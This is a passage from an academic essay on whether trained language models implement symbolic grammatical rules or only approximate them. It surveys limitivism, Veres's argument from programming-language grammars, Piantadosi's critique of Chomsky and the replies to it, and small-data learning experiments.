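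Current models are hard to test more strictly because the companies that make the most capable ones rarely publish the training data. Hofmann and colleagues could verify that *cormasive* was new to GPT-J, but they could not check this for GPT-4. Newly invented words avoid this problem, whereas training text drawn from much of the internet almost certainly includes a familiar noun like *hedgehog* as an object.

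### How structured vectors can fail on new combinations

The failures on new combinations seem to conflict with the tensor product results, which indicate that language models encode words and their positions systematically. McCoy and colleagues suggest that both findings could be true, because a network might develop structured representations only for combinations that appeared in its training data.

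McCoy and colleagues use the example of Word2Vec, which is simply a table with one vector for each word. Researchers found that subtracting the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and adding the vector for *woman* gives approximately the vector for *queen*. Later work questioned this result, but McCoy and colleagues need it only to illustrate a possibility.

Suppose that training produces vectors of two numbers, the first for royalty and the second for being female. *Man* is (0, 0), *woman* is (0, 1), *king* is (1, 0) and *queen* is (1, 1). Then

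$$\text{king}-\text{man}+\text{woman}=(1,0)-(0,0)+(0,1)=(1,1)=\text{queen}$$

The table stores four separate vectors, and training has moved each one into place. It does not build *queen* out of "royal" and "female", although it looks as if it does. If the training data had never contained *queen*, the word's vector would have kept its random starting value, perhaps (0.3, −0.7). We could still infer from the other three vectors where *queen* belongs, but the table has no mechanism for moving it there.

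The tensor product results do not rule out something similar in a language model, because all the tested combinations could have appeared in the models' training data.

The comparison with a table has limits, because a transformer computes the vector for "hedgehog as object" from the entry for *hedgehog* and the surrounding words, so what it has learned about other objects could carry over. But training has adjusted that computation only for nouns that appeared as objects, and the computation might depend on features that *hedgehog* lacks. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether their explanation applies to transformers.

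An experiment could test this directly. Researchers would train a network on text in which *hedgehog* is never an object, fit the tensor product equation to the other combinations, and use it to predict the missing vector. They would then give the network a sentence with *hedgehog* as the object and replace its own vectors with the predicted ones. If this corrected the mistake, the network could process hedgehogs as objects but would fail to encode them properly. If the mistake remained, the later layers would not treat all objects alike, and the network would lack the general rule even though its representations were structured.

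## Positions between elimination and implementation

Neither reading describes well a network that encodes words and positions systematically but still mishandles *hedgehog* as an object. The implementational reading requires the network to match a symbolic theory, and the eliminative reading denies any principled match. But a match could be principled yet inexact, or hold for only some of what the network does. Several researchers think trained networks are like this, though they disagree about where the symbols are and how much they explain.

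### Limitivism and Newton's laws

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, describes neural networks as continuous systems whose numbers stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use. Instead of the concept "noun", for example, a network would have many small features that nouns tend to share. In his view, rules describe an ideal competence, and performance departs from it because the network satisfies many soft constraints at once, any of which the others can outweigh. He compared the relation between connectionist and symbolic models to that between quantum and classical mechanics.

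The comparison is easier to work through with Newton's laws and relativity. Newton's formula for momentum, mass times velocity, gives a figure that is too low by the fraction

$$1-\sqrt{1-\frac{v^2}{c^2}}\approx\frac{v^2}{2c^2}$$

where $v$ is the object's speed, $c$ is the speed of light, and the approximation on the right holds for low speeds. For an airliner flying at 250 metres per second, the error is about one part in three trillion. At half the speed of light it is 13 percent. Newton's formula is never exactly right for a moving object, but its error shrinks towards zero as the speed does, and relativity tells us in advance how large the error will be. According to limitivism, symbolic rules are related to a network's activity in the same way.

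Whether limitivism differs from elimination depends on how large the rules' errors are. One could object that limitivism is just a form of elimination, because if relativity is true, Newton's laws are false. But the eliminative reading allows rules only as rough summaries, and a formula that is off by one part in three trillion is too accurate to be called a rough summary. A formula that is off by 13 percent would fit that description better.

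Smolensky (1987), in *Connectionist Reduction of Rule Interpretation*, was writing about the human mind. He treats a connectionist model as only a good approximation to the brain, so a symbolic theory of a person is an approximation to an approximation. McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, apply limitivism to trained networks. They are explaining the network itself, so the symbolic theory only has to approximate the network. Its success in doing so is little evidence that the network approximates the brain.

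### Idealised vectors that work better than real ones

Their most interesting evidence comes from the decoder, the network they had trained to reconstruct sentences from the vectors for full stops. Although they had trained it only on the language model's own vectors, it was more accurate with the versions computed from the tensor product equation. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, its accuracy was 0.71 with the model's own vectors and 0.96 with the computed ones.

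Surprisingly, the decoder makes fewer mistakes with the equation's imitations of the model's vectors than with the vectors themselves. To explain this, McCoy and colleagues suppose that the model's vectors have a slightly distorted symbolic structure. The decoder learns to use the structure, and the distortions cause some of its mistakes. The equation reproduces the structure without the distortions.

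The example of "house boat" shows how this could happen. The vector for "house" was (1, 2) and the vector for "boat" was (3, 0). Suppose a decoder extracts a vector for the first position and chooses the nearest word. If distortion turns (1, 2) into (1.9, 1.1), the result is still closer to "house", so the decoder answers correctly. If distortion turns it into (2.2, 0.9), "boat" is closer and the decoder makes a mistake. An equation fitted to many phrases averages out distortions that differ from phrase to phrase, so it would give something close to (1, 2) every time.

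The score of 0.71 also makes the distortion look worse than it is, because a sentence with even one wrong word counts as wrong. If a sentence has 12 words and errors are independent, 0.71 corresponds to getting about 97.2 percent of words right, and 0.96 to about 99.7 percent.

McCoy and colleagues also cite their edits to GPT-OSS, which succeeded 90.3 percent of the time on average. They argue that this rate is high enough to show that the model uses something like the symbols they had identified, but too low for the model to be treating them exactly as a symbol system would.

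### Could the errors come from the wrong roles?

The argument from the edits has a gap, because a network could implement one symbol system exactly while researchers test it for another, and the poor match would look like approximation. In the experiments on reversing lists, for example, counting each item's position from both ends described the networks almost perfectly, but someone who had tried counting only from the left would have concluded that the networks were at best roughly symbolic.

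McCoy and colleagues assumed the same roles in every layer of GPT-OSS, but they acknowledge that this may be flawed, since different layers probably encode different information. They also think it plausible that networks sometimes mix roles based on word order with grammatical ones. The equation can still hold if the roles make unnecessary distinctions, but not if they leave out distinctions the network makes. If GPT-OSS used word order in some places and grammatical positions in others, edits based on grammatical positions alone could fail, even if the model used both with perfect precision.

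A perfect score may be the wrong standard for the edits, because some of the failed edits may have produced problems that GPT-OSS would have got wrong anyway. Without edits, GPT-OSS got 76 percent of the syllogisms right, 94 percent of the passive sentences, and more than 96 percent of the problems in each of the other four tasks. The average is at least 92 percent, not far above the 90.3 percent for the edits, though the comparison is rough because the 31 types of edit don't divide evenly among the six tasks.

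The difference between 0.71 and 0.96 is harder to attribute to a wrong choice of roles. If the roles had left out distinctions that the decoder needed, the equation's vectors should have worked worse than the originals, as they did when the roles ignored word order.

Another possible explanation is that the vector for a full stop contains an exact symbolic code mixed with other information. The vector has to help the model predict what comes next, so it probably contains more than the words of the sentence. A decoder trained on 200,000 sentences might not learn to separate the two completely, and the equation would make its task easier by leaving the other information out. In that case, the model's code would be exact and only the decoder's reading of it would be approximate. Researchers could test this by training decoders on more sentences. If the score with the model's own vectors rose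 from 0.71 towards 0.96, the lower score was due to the decoder.

The model might also have lost some of the words. The researchers calculate the equation's vector directly from the sentence, so every word contributes to it, whereas GPT-OSS may have forgotten an adjective by the time it reaches the full stop. A computer with faulty memory loses symbols too, and its program is no less symbolic for that. What matters is what the model has in place of the missing word. If it has a different word or nothing at all, this looks like a symbol system with a fault. If it has a vector halfway between "runner" and "sailor", it is in a state for which an ordinary symbol system has no counterpart, and limitivism describes it better. (McCoy and colleagues mention an extension of their method in which a position can hold a weighted blend of words, which would be a natural way to look for such states.)

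Limitivism therefore combines the implementational claim that symbols structure the network's processing with the eliminative claim that only the numbers describe it exactly. It would be wrong about a network if some other choice of roles removed the errors entirely, since the network would then implement those symbols. It would also be wrong if an equation with the same number of arbitrary roles worked as well as one with meaningful roles. The tests with letters count against that possibility for small networks, because roles based on neighbouring letters did worse even though there were far more of them.

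### Symbols in the problem but not in the solution

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for an information-processing system. The computational level describes the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the third describes the hardware. Griffiths and colleagues place symbolic systems at the computational level and neural networks at the algorithmic level. In subject-verb agreement, a grammar would specify which verb form goes with which subject, and a network's vectors and weights would compute that form, possibly without containing anything that corresponds to the grammar.

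Researchers used to take people's ability to combine ideas, produce new sentences and learn from few examples as evidence that human thought is symbolic. Griffiths and colleagues argue that neural networks now do comparably well by the same standards, so these abilities no longer show that the underlying process is symbolic. But the networks learned from data that symbolic systems generated, and people also spend their lives surrounded by such systems. A symbolic description can therefore still capture what both had to learn.

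Learning from few examples is the hardest part of this argument. Suppose two learners are told that "1, 2 → 3" is valid and asked what else might be. One guesses "3, 4 → 5" because it is counting, and the other "3, 4 → 3" because it prefers familiar characters. The example fits both guesses, so the difference comes from the learners' *inductive biases*, their tendencies to prefer some solutions to others. Until recently only symbolic models reproduced human biases, but Griffiths and colleagues report that meta-learning can now give networks similar ones. However, children learn a language from an estimated 10 million to 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions, and their linguistic abilities are less impressive when they train on as little as a child gets. This difference in data weakens the claim that networks show how people solve the same problem, though it doesn't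 affect the proposal's claims about trained networks.

An advocate of elimination could accept most of the proposal, since Rumelhart and McClelland also allowed rules as descriptions. But Griffiths and colleagues also use the description to explain why a network has the abilities it does, since these result from the structure of the problem it was trained on. In this respect they agree with the implementational reading that symbols are indispensable. However, the four-rule and ten-rule grammars for our small fragment of English specify the same verbs for the same sentences, so they describe the same problem. We cannot tell from the computational level alone which of them a network uses, or whether it uses either.

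Finding symbols at the algorithmic level would count against a strict division between the two levels. Yang and colleagues found some evidence of such symbols in Llama3-70B, where certain attention heads replace words with variables. McCoy, who co-wrote the levels proposal, concluded with colleagues in 2026 that symbols matter in language models' internal processing as well as in their training. The proposal itself is less strict than a short summary suggests, however, since Griffiths and colleagues expect the truth to lie somewhere between implementing symbols and eliminating them, and call for a better theory of when one system implements another.

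### Moving between discrete and graded processing

Boleda agrees that the answer lies in between, but she places both the discrete and the graded parts inside the network. Her simplest illustration is the sigmoid function, the S-shaped curve that set each output unit's chance of switching on in the 1986 past-tense network. When the input rises from 0 to 1, the output goes from 0.50 to 0.73, so the unit responds gradually. When the input rises from 6 to 7, the output goes only from 0.998 to 0.999, so the unit behaves almost like a switch that is on. The same unit can do both, and training determines which range it works in.

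She finds a similar contrast between attention heads in BERT. One head specialises in possessives. In a sentence about employees working at "its giant Renton, Walsh, plant", it links "its" sharply to "plant", despite the several words between them. Another head spreads its attention broadly over the sentence in a pattern with no clear interpretation. She also cites evidence that some neurons for grammatical properties reappear when researchers train the same language model again, which suggests that something about language itself makes them likely to develop.

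Boleda thinks language calls for this mixture. English grammar requires "is" in "A student is crossing the street", but allows both "is" and "are" after "A group of students from New Zealand", because a group is a single thing with many members. The choice between "fast" and "swift" is even fuzzier, with no strict rule to settle it.

Her view agrees with the implementational reading that small, interpretable parts of a network perform grammatical functions, and with the eliminative reading that much of language needs no such parts. A network that was equally graded everywhere, or one that handled word meaning as discretely as grammar, would be evidence against her view.

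The evidence Boleda reviews doesn't yet test whether models process grammar more discretely than meaning, because she deliberately concentrates on near-discrete processing of grammar. Researchers could test this by counting how many units they have to change to turn "is" into "are", and how many to turn "fast" into "swift". If the numbers were about the same, the claim would be hard to maintain. Boleda also says that models can do "everything in between" the two modes. No single result could contradict that without a prediction about which mode a model will use for which task.

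Boleda's requirement of a small sub-unit also fits poorly with the best evidence for symbols in GPT-OSS. When McCoy and colleagues moved an adjective from the object to the subject, their edit changed every number in the vectors concerned, so the systematic structure they found was not confined to a small group of units. Boleda's evidence is mainly about discreteness, which is a separate property from symbolic structure. A network can have symbols that are spread across many units, and it can also have switch-like neurons that belong to no larger system.

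### Grammar as a real pattern

The philosopher Daniel Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every item, even if the description contains mistakes. Suppose a model chooses between "is" and "are" in 1,000 sentences and picks each half the time. Listing its choices takes 1,000 bits, one for each choice. If a rule predicts 97 percent of the choices, stating the rule and identifying the 30 exceptions takes about 200 bits. If the rule predicts only 79 percent, the exceptions take about 750 bits, so the rule saves much less.

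Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, use Dennett's idea to answer the objection that people have a perfect grammatical competence behind their slips, while a network has only its imperfect performance. They reply that researchers observe only performance in people too, and that competence is a pattern researchers infer because it explains what they observe. They add that one can similarly distinguish the knowledge in a network's vectors from a decoder's success in extracting it. We needed this distinction to ask whether the score of 0.71 reflects GPT-OSS's code or the decoder.

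The pattern is easy to miss in a model's raw probabilities. GPT-2 gives "Snails died the old" about 64 times the probability of "The ancient crustaceans expired", even though only the second is grammatical, because its words are rarer. Comparing the probabilities of "is" and "are" after the same words removes this effect. Futrell and Mahowald present results for sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are", in which GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability for every plural subject and for 79 percent of singular ones. People get 85 percent right on the same task.

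On this view, as on the implementational reading, grammar is worth keeping, because it gives the best available description of how language works. But the pattern can be real even if nothing inside the network corresponds to it, and the eliminative reading requires only that nothing does. Dennett's test is also easy to pass. In ordinary text, the noun nearest to the verb is often its subject, so the nearest-noun heuristic also predicts verbs much better than chance. The heuristic has to be stated only once, and over enough sentences it shortens the description of the text by more than its own length. It is then a real pattern too, but it doesn't follow that a model uses it.

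One of the 25 commentaries on the article makes a stronger claim, that language models solve linguistic tasks by implementing algorithms. An algorithm, unlike a pattern in the output, has to correspond to something that happens inside the model. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, accept that networks can in principle implement rich systems for generating sentences, and write that whether a particular network does so is an empirical question.

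Futrell and Mahowald are much firmer in rejecting an argument from the other side, that language models have no grammar because they learn from strings of words and the statistics of strings cannot capture grammar. They answer that people learn language from sound, yet nobody concludes that people can represent only sounds. As evidence they cite work on networks that turn statements into questions. Earlier networks learned a shortcut based on word order, but later ones, trained on the same data with a more realistic objective, learned to use the hierarchical structure of the sentence.

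They also claim that probes and causal interventions show hierarchical structure inside language models, although they concede that the models sometimes analyse a sentence wrongly and do not always generalise as people do. This claim goes further than the appeal to real patterns. Evidence about a model's outputs can establish that grammar is a useful description of them, but someone could accept that and still hold the eliminative reading. The claim about internal structure depends on the interventions.

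If a description without grammatical categories predicted a model's choices as accurately as a grammatical one, and was at least as short, that would count against treating grammar as the real pattern. Hofmann and colleagues found a small example in GPT-J's nouns in *-ity* and *-ness*, where comparison with stored words predicted the model's choices slightly better than one set of rules. A similar result for agreement would be far more damaging, as would a demonstration that no short description works at all, which some researchers expect. Futrell and Mahowald quote Hinton's remark that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

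### How much error "approximately" can allow

No result can refute the claim that networks approximately implement rules unless its proponents say how much error is too much. Without that limit, they can call a network a very good approximation if it behaves exactly as a rule predicts and a poor one if it often fails.

Newton's laws avoid this problem because their error depends on a known quantity, the ratio $v/c$. Limitivism has no agreed equivalent. McCoy and colleagues say they are agnostic about which limit matters, and suggest several candidates: unlimited training, unlimited computation, perfect numerical precision, noise that falls to zero, and graded operations that become increasingly sharp. These candidates lead to different predictions. If sharpness matters, replacing a network's graded operations with sharper ones should bring its behaviour closer to the rules. Rumelhart and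 McClelland controlled sharpness by dividing the input to the sigmoid function by a number $T$. When the input is 1, the output is 0.73 if $T$ is 1 and 0.99995 if $T$ is 0.1. If training matters, the equation should fit later saved copies of a model such as Pythia better than earlier ones. Someone who named the limit beforehand would be wrong if the error stayed the same or grew as the network approached it.

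The size of the error also needs a bound, and the distances between the symbols themselves provide one. If $\delta$ is the distance between the two closest word vectors, then a decoder that chooses the nearest word is certain to be right whenever the distortion $\varepsilon$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\delta}{2}$$

In our example, "house" and "boat" are about 2.83 apart, so any distortion below 1.41 is harmless. The vector (1.9, 1.1) was within this limit, and (2.2, 0.9) was outside it.

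Grammar often takes several steps, so the distortion has to stay within the bound at every step. Suppose each step moves the vector for "house" another 0.3 towards "boat". After five steps it has moved 1.5, and the decoder reads it as "boat". If the network restored the vector to (1, 2) after every step, the distortion would never exceed 0.3. Digital computers work this way. Their voltages are never exactly right, but the circuits keep correcting them, and we don't say that a computer only approximately implements its program.

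This makes limitivism falsifiable. If a network keeps its distortions within the bound by correcting them, it implements the symbols as fully as a computer does, and "approximately" adds nothing. If the distortions regularly exceed the bound after one step, the symbols are only a rough summary, as eliminativists claim. Limitivism would be right about a network whose distortions stay within the bound in short computations but exceed it in longer ones. Researchers could test this by measuring how far a word's vector has moved after each operation, using symbols and roles chosen before the test.

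Researchers could also check whether the errors fall where a limitivist should expect them. If soft constraints produce the behaviour, a network should make errors most often when familiar associations conflict with the sentence's structure, as in "The onion chopped the chef". McCoy and colleagues leave open whether the departures from exact symbols are just noise, but think they may help networks combine systematic rules with the fuzzier parts of language. Random noise would affect "The onion chopped the chef" and "The chef chopped the onion" equally, so a consistent difference between them would be evidence that the departures are more than noise.

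## What the implementational reading would mean for theories of language

If researchers proved that a language model implements the rule of subject-verb agreement, linguists might reply that they already had the rule and so have learned nothing about English. If the model turned out to have no such rule, they might reply that its success shows nothing about people. Veres makes both objections, mainly using evidence from computer code.

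### An argument from computer code

Programming languages have grammars much like our small grammar of English. John Backus of IBM took the idea from Chomsky's early work, and computer scientists still use a notation named after Backus and Peter Naur. Here is part of the grammar of a simple programming language:

```
Statement  →  if Expression then Statement
Statement  →  if Expression then Statement else Statement
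Statement  →  Other
```

A compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, uses the programming language's grammar to analyse the code. It rejects anything the grammar does not generate.

Veres starts from what his opponents believe and derives an absurd conclusion:

1. Suppose that when a network succeeds with a language and nobody has given it rules, its success is evidence that the language has no grammar.
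2. Networks also succeed in writing code, and nobody has built the grammar of code into them.
3. Code does not differ from natural language in any way that matters here.
4. So the success of networks is evidence that code has no grammar.
5. But code does have a grammar, which determines what is valid.

Therefore the supposition is false, and the success of language models is no evidence against grammar in natural language.

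For premise 2, Veres relies on results from 2021. In one study, Dan Hendrycks and others collected 10,000 programming problems and tested several models on them. One model, GPT-Neo, had syntax errors in only about 3 percent of its solutions to the introductory problems and about 5 percent of its solutions to the hardest ones. But the programs seldom worked, and even the best model passed less than 15 percent of the tests for the introductory problems. On an easier set of problems, the smallest models wrote syntactically correct Python about 80 percent of the time and the larger ones over 90 percent. In *A Précis of Language Models are not Models of Language*, Veres (2022) adds that over 90 percent of the solutions from OpenAI's Codex were syntactically correct, although Codex solved at most 60 percent of the problems.

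These models are old, but lower error rates would only strengthen Veres's argument, because it depends on the models' success. He thinks this makes it more durable than earlier arguments about what networks cannot do, which weakened as networks improved.

### Grammars that people write and grammars they have to discover

Premise 3 is the weakest. Our three rules allow two analyses of "if A then if B then X else Y", because "else" can belong to either "if". When A is false, the program does Y on one analysis and nothing on the other. The designers of a programming language choose one analysis, and their choice makes it correct. "The guard saw the man with the telescope" is also ambiguous, but no one can stipulate how English speakers analyse it. A linguist who proposes a grammar of English is making a claim about speakers that may be false. Veres admits this difference in the *Précis*, where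 he calls the role of generative grammar in natural language "merely a hypothesis".

Whether it matters that people wrote the grammars of programming languages depends on how someone argues from a network's success to a conclusion about grammar. It doesn't matter if the argument is that success is unlikely when a language has a grammar, because networks succeed with code, which has one. Suppose, for illustration, that networks succeed with 95 percent of the languages that have a grammar. Even if they succeeded with every language that has none, a success would multiply the odds against a grammar by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

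A better eliminative argument is indirect. Many researchers believed that speakers must have rules in their heads because nothing else could produce grammatical speech. Suppose people's grammatical speech has probability 0.9 if they have rules and 0.1 if they don't. Someone who was initially 50 percent confident that people have rules would become 90 percent confident after considering this evidence. If a network with no rules produces equally good sentences, we might raise the probability of grammatical speech without rules from 0.1 to 0.6. The same person's confidence should then fall to 60 percent.

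Veres's argument does not affect this reasoning. We know that Python has a grammar from its designers' specification, not from the fact that programmers write valid Python. A network that wrote perfect Python without rules would not change that specification. But it would undermine the claim that *programmers* must have the grammar in their heads because nothing else could produce valid code. Veres's argument therefore succeeds against the direct inference but not the indirect one, which is closer to what Rumelhart and McClelland had in mind when they wrote about children.

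### Veres's dilemma

The indirect argument needs a network that has no rules inside it. Veres considers both possibilities for a model that writes code:

- It may have learned the grammar. In that case it is an implementational system, compatible with what linguists already believed, and Veres calls such systems "theoretically uninteresting". It cannot explain why some strings are valid, because the grammar already explains that.
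- It may have learned only the statistical properties of its training data and be extrapolating from them. In that case it can imitate the products of a formal system without knowing the rules, and its success with English tells us nothing about whether English has a grammar.

The dilemma resembles Fodor and Pylyshyn's, except that they expected a network without symbols to fall short as a theory of the mind, while Veres begins with networks that succeed. He favours the second possibility, arguing that the simplest assumption is that models handle code and English in the same way, without a grammar. It is reasonable to assume that they handle both in the same way, but the claim that they do so without a grammar needs evidence from inside the models. The evidence he cites comes mainly from probes, which cannot settle the question.

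Veres also suggests calling these systems "corpus models", because what they learn depends so much on their training text. Researchers who filter this text often judge its quality by how closely it resembles Wikipedia, which consists mostly of edited, grammatical sentences. Veres suspects that people who reject the linguist's notion of a grammatical sentence are bringing it back when they choose the data.

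Neither side of the dilemma is as harmless to linguistics as Veres thinks. A network that can imitate a formal system without knowing its rules is exactly what the indirect argument requires.

Veres does allow that a model that had learned a grammar would be interesting for its ability to learn rules without explicit instruction. He treats this as a minor exception, but how anyone can learn a grammar from examples is one of the main questions Chomsky raised about language, and Steven Piantadosi thinks language models have answered it.

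### Piantadosi's case and the replies

Generative linguistics is the tradition, founded by Chomsky, that describes a speaker's knowledge of language as a system for generating sentences. Many of its members hold that children are born with part of this system, which they call universal grammar. Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky’s approach to language*, claims that machine learning has "subverted and bypassed" the whole framework. We can set out his case as follows:

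1. Language models learn syntax by predicting words, and nobody builds grammatical rules or a universal grammar into them.
2. Generative linguists claimed that such learning was impossible.
3. A language model is also a genuine theory of language, and it has more in common with theories based on graded computation and memorised constructions than with Chomsky's.
4. As a theory, it is better than anything generative linguists have proposed.

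Therefore language models refute Chomsky's approach.

Premise 1 is about what a model has before training, so it is consistent with the trained model containing rules. Piantadosi himself attributes "representations of syntactic and semantic structure" to the theories that language models implement, in the abstract of his preprint. His attack on Chomsky is therefore compatible with the implementational reading.

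Most of the replies concern premises 3 and 4. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, argue that a scientific theory has to provide explanations people can interpret, not just predictions. They compare language models to aeroplanes, which fly but don't help us much to understand how birds fly. Fulton (2023), in *Language Models, Theory, and Tools*, reports another reply, by Rawski and Baumont, that draws on the history of astronomy. The earth-centred model predicted the paths of the planets well, while the sun-centred model at first "predicted worse, yet explained far more".

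Ben Ambridge and Liam Blything defended premise 3 in 2024. They found that a language model's judgements about how verbs can combine with other words matched those of students, and concluded that "the model is the theory". In *Large Language Models*, Müller (2025) asks us to imagine that engineers built a perfect copy of someone's brain. The copy would judge sentences exactly as that person does, so no theory could predict the person's judgements better. But linguists would understand language no better than before, because they would have two brains to explain. Ambridge and Blything also point out that anyone can read every detail of a model's program. Müller replies that we know what the program does, but not what the trained network does.

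Müller's argument convinces me that a model as it stands is not a theory, but it doesn't show that no one could extract a theory from the model. If researchers described the algorithm inside a network and showed by intervening that the description was correct, they would have an explanation people can interpret. Its content would matter a great deal to Piantadosi. If it was a grammar that linguists had already written, researchers would have extracted the linguists' own theory from the model, not a rival to it.

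Some replies set too strict a standard for what counts as a theory. Danny Fox and Roni Katzir argue that language models are not scientific theories, partly because they do not distinguish competence (what speakers know about their language) from performance (what they actually say). Müller objects that some linguists who study how people use language also reject this distinction, and their theories are still theories, which at most are wrong for lacking it.

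Müller also thinks that Chomsky's approach had problems long before language models. Early versions explained some sentences by transformations, operations that change one structure into another. If speakers carried out these operations, sentences that require more of them should be harder to process, but psychologists had concluded by 1974 that they are not. Because today's models differ from human brains in many ways, Müller denies that they refute Chomsky, but he thinks their success makes claims about innate grammar less plausible.

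Chesi (2025), in *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling*, takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that the success of some language models supports several ideas from generative linguistics. He treats a network's design as a possible implementation of assumptions about structure, and he distinguishes an adult's grammar from the device that let the adult acquire it. In the article that started this exchange, he had urged generative linguists to state their theories precisely enough to test them on the same data as language models. Ramchand (2025) contrasts this call for rigour with Piantadosi's attack on the foundations.

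### Learned rules and innate rules

Premises 1 and 2 of Piantadosi's case do not depend on whether a model is a theory. They concern two easily confused claims. The stronger is that *no* learner could acquire a grammar from examples without innate grammatical knowledge, and the weaker is that *children* have such knowledge and use it.

A single learner that succeeds without innate grammar refutes the stronger claim, however little it resembles a child. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) compares this to the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of counters on a grid and moved any counter that had too few neighbours of its own kind, for example fewer than a third. Segregated areas appeared, although a counter could stay where most of its neighbours were of the other kind. The model shows that segregation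 can arise without strong prejudice, even though the grid does not resemble a real city. Suzuki and Sugawara call this a *how-possibly* explanation, whereas a *how-actually* explanation would identify what caused segregation in a particular city.

For the stronger claim about innateness, it matters only that nobody built rules into the model, not whether the model contains them after training. The implementational reading may even strengthen the case against this claim. A nativist, who believes that grammatical knowledge is innate, could object that a network without rules has only imitated a grammar well, not acquired one. That objection would fail against a network that had learned the rules.

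The weaker claim is harder to test, because large models receive far more text than any child hears. Researchers have therefore trained small models on amounts of language closer to a child's. Millière reviews the results, which mostly favour learning:

- In a competition called the BabyLM Challenge, the best model trained on 100 million words scored only about 3 percent below people on a test of grammatical judgement.
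- Ethan Wilcox and others found that models trained on 90 million words learned how fillers and gaps work in English, and most of the restrictions on where gaps can occur.
- Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from the training text. Their models still learned to accept such phrases, probably by generalising from related ones.
- Aditya Yedetore and others trained models on 9.6 million words of speech to children. The models did not learn the rule for yes/no questions and relied on the order of words or on particular words instead.

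The last experiment tests one of Chomsky's favourite examples. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is", because it belongs to the main clause. A learner that moves the first one instead produces "Is the boy who smiling is happy?"

Positive results are more informative than negative ones here. If a model succeeds with only text, the text is sufficient for some learner, whereas a model that fails may lack something other than innate grammar, such as sight, conversation or a purpose for speaking. But the successes are limited as evidence about children because, as Suzuki and Sugawara point out, many of the best BabyLM models went through the same text hundreds or thousands of times.

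Nativists also object that if a network learns unnatural languages as easily as natural ones, it lacks the constraints that shape human languages. Julie Kallini and others tested whether networks do this by training copies of GPT-2 on altered versions of English. The copies learned shuffled English less well than unshuffled English, and did worst when the shuffling followed no fixed pattern. However, Ziv and colleagues found that many models learn patterns that occur in no known language more readily than natural ones. They also found that models do badly on some complex constructions. Johnsen tested different models on some of the same constructions and reached a more favourable conclusion.

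Even a clear success would not show that children start with nothing, because every network has inductive biases, many of which come from its design. The disagreement is over whether the innate part has to be about grammar. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people might even learn the tendency to combine familiar parts in new ways. Through meta-learning, a network can develop a second way of learning, which uses the examples in its input and leaves its weights unchanged. It can generalise in ways that learning by changing weights does not. If the same is true of people, older children should be better than younger ones at combining rules, and Russin and colleagues cite studies in which they are.

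### When an implementation is "mere"

Even if a network learns rules through training, Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that it merely implements a symbolic theory. Russin and colleagues think this conclusion is too quick. A transformer that combines words systematically may have learned to implement a classical symbol system, but its systematic behavior doesn't show that it must have.

If having a classical symbol system just means behaving systematically, then every network that behaves systematically has one by definition, and attributing one to a network only describes its behaviour again without explaining it. Supporters of symbolic theories rejected behaviourism, the view that psychology should study only behaviour, because they wanted to identify the mechanisms that produce behaviour. So if a symbolic theory is to explain what a network does, researchers have to look for the mechanism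 inside the network, and they may not find it.

A neural network that implements linguistic rules may still be more than a "mere" implementation. The word "mere" fits a hybrid system, because the symbols that engineers built in explain its systematic behaviour and the network adds nothing to that explanation. It also fits a network that exactly matches a complete symbolic theory. But Russin and colleagues think that trained networks more often reproduce some parts of classical theories and depart from others. Linguists can learn something new from such networks about the structures they had proposed.

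For example, Millière describes a 2024 experiment in which Samuel Marks and others looked for the parts of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, that handle subject-verb agreement. Fewer than 100 features accounted for a large proportion of the model's behaviour. In the early layers, some features detected the number of the main subject, and others detected the start of a phrase that might come between the subject and its verb, such as "to the cabinet". The model then moved the subject's number to the end of that phrase, where the last layers could use it to choose the verb.

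Our small grammar requires n to have the same value in the subject and the verb. It doesn't specify how a speaker or a machine keeps track of n through the words between them. This experiment would show someone who already accepted the grammar one way to do it, and psychologists could test whether people do something similar.

Veres's claim that implementational systems are uninteresting is therefore much more plausible for Python than for English. Python's designers have published its grammar, so they could learn nothing about which programs are valid by studying a network that had learned it. Linguists still disagree about the grammar of English. If a network matched one proposed grammar and not its rivals, they would at least know which grammar a learner of this kind arrives at, but they would need other evidence to show that people arrive at the same one.

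### Three positions on language models and linguistics

Suzuki and Sugawara sort the participants in this debate into three groups and think each group makes a mistake about explanation:

| Position | View of language models | Supporters they name | Mistake, in their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulationism | Irrelevant to theories of human language | Kodner and colleagues, Fox and Katzir, Müller | Dismissing how-possibly explanations because they are not how-actually explanations |
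| Eliminativism | Able to replace traditional linguistic theories | Piantadosi, Ambridge and Blything | Treating a how-possibly explanation as a how-actually one |
| Conciliationism | Useful for testing and refining linguistic theories | Millière, Futrell and Mahowald | Leaving it unclear what exactly the models contribute |

The classification is useful, though some people fit it badly. Müller denies that models are theories of language, but he also says their success makes innate grammar less plausible, which a strict insulationist could not say. Suzuki and Sugawara do not classify Veres, but he would belong with the insulationists, although he reaches their conclusion from the models' successes, whereas most of them emphasize the differences between models and people. Russin and colleagues would belong with the conciliationists.

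In this table, "eliminativism" is a view about what should happen to linguistic theories, while the eliminative reading is a view about what is inside a network. Someone could find grammatical rules in a language model and still want to replace linguists' theories with the model, or be sure that a model has no rules and still insist that linguists should ignore it.

On any of the three positions, finding a rule in a network does not by itself show that people use that rule. Suzuki and Sugawara set two requirements for a how-actually explanation of human language. First, the model must receive the same kind of input as people and predict their behaviour broadly. Second, its internal states must correspond to those of the brain. They conclude that current models meet neither requirement. For example, models underestimate how much readers struggle with sentences whose structure is misleading.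 In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and others found that transformers could predict a good deal of the brain activity of people processing sentences. But a later analysis of some of the same data attributed much of that success to simple features such as sentence length and word position.

### What a researcher gives up

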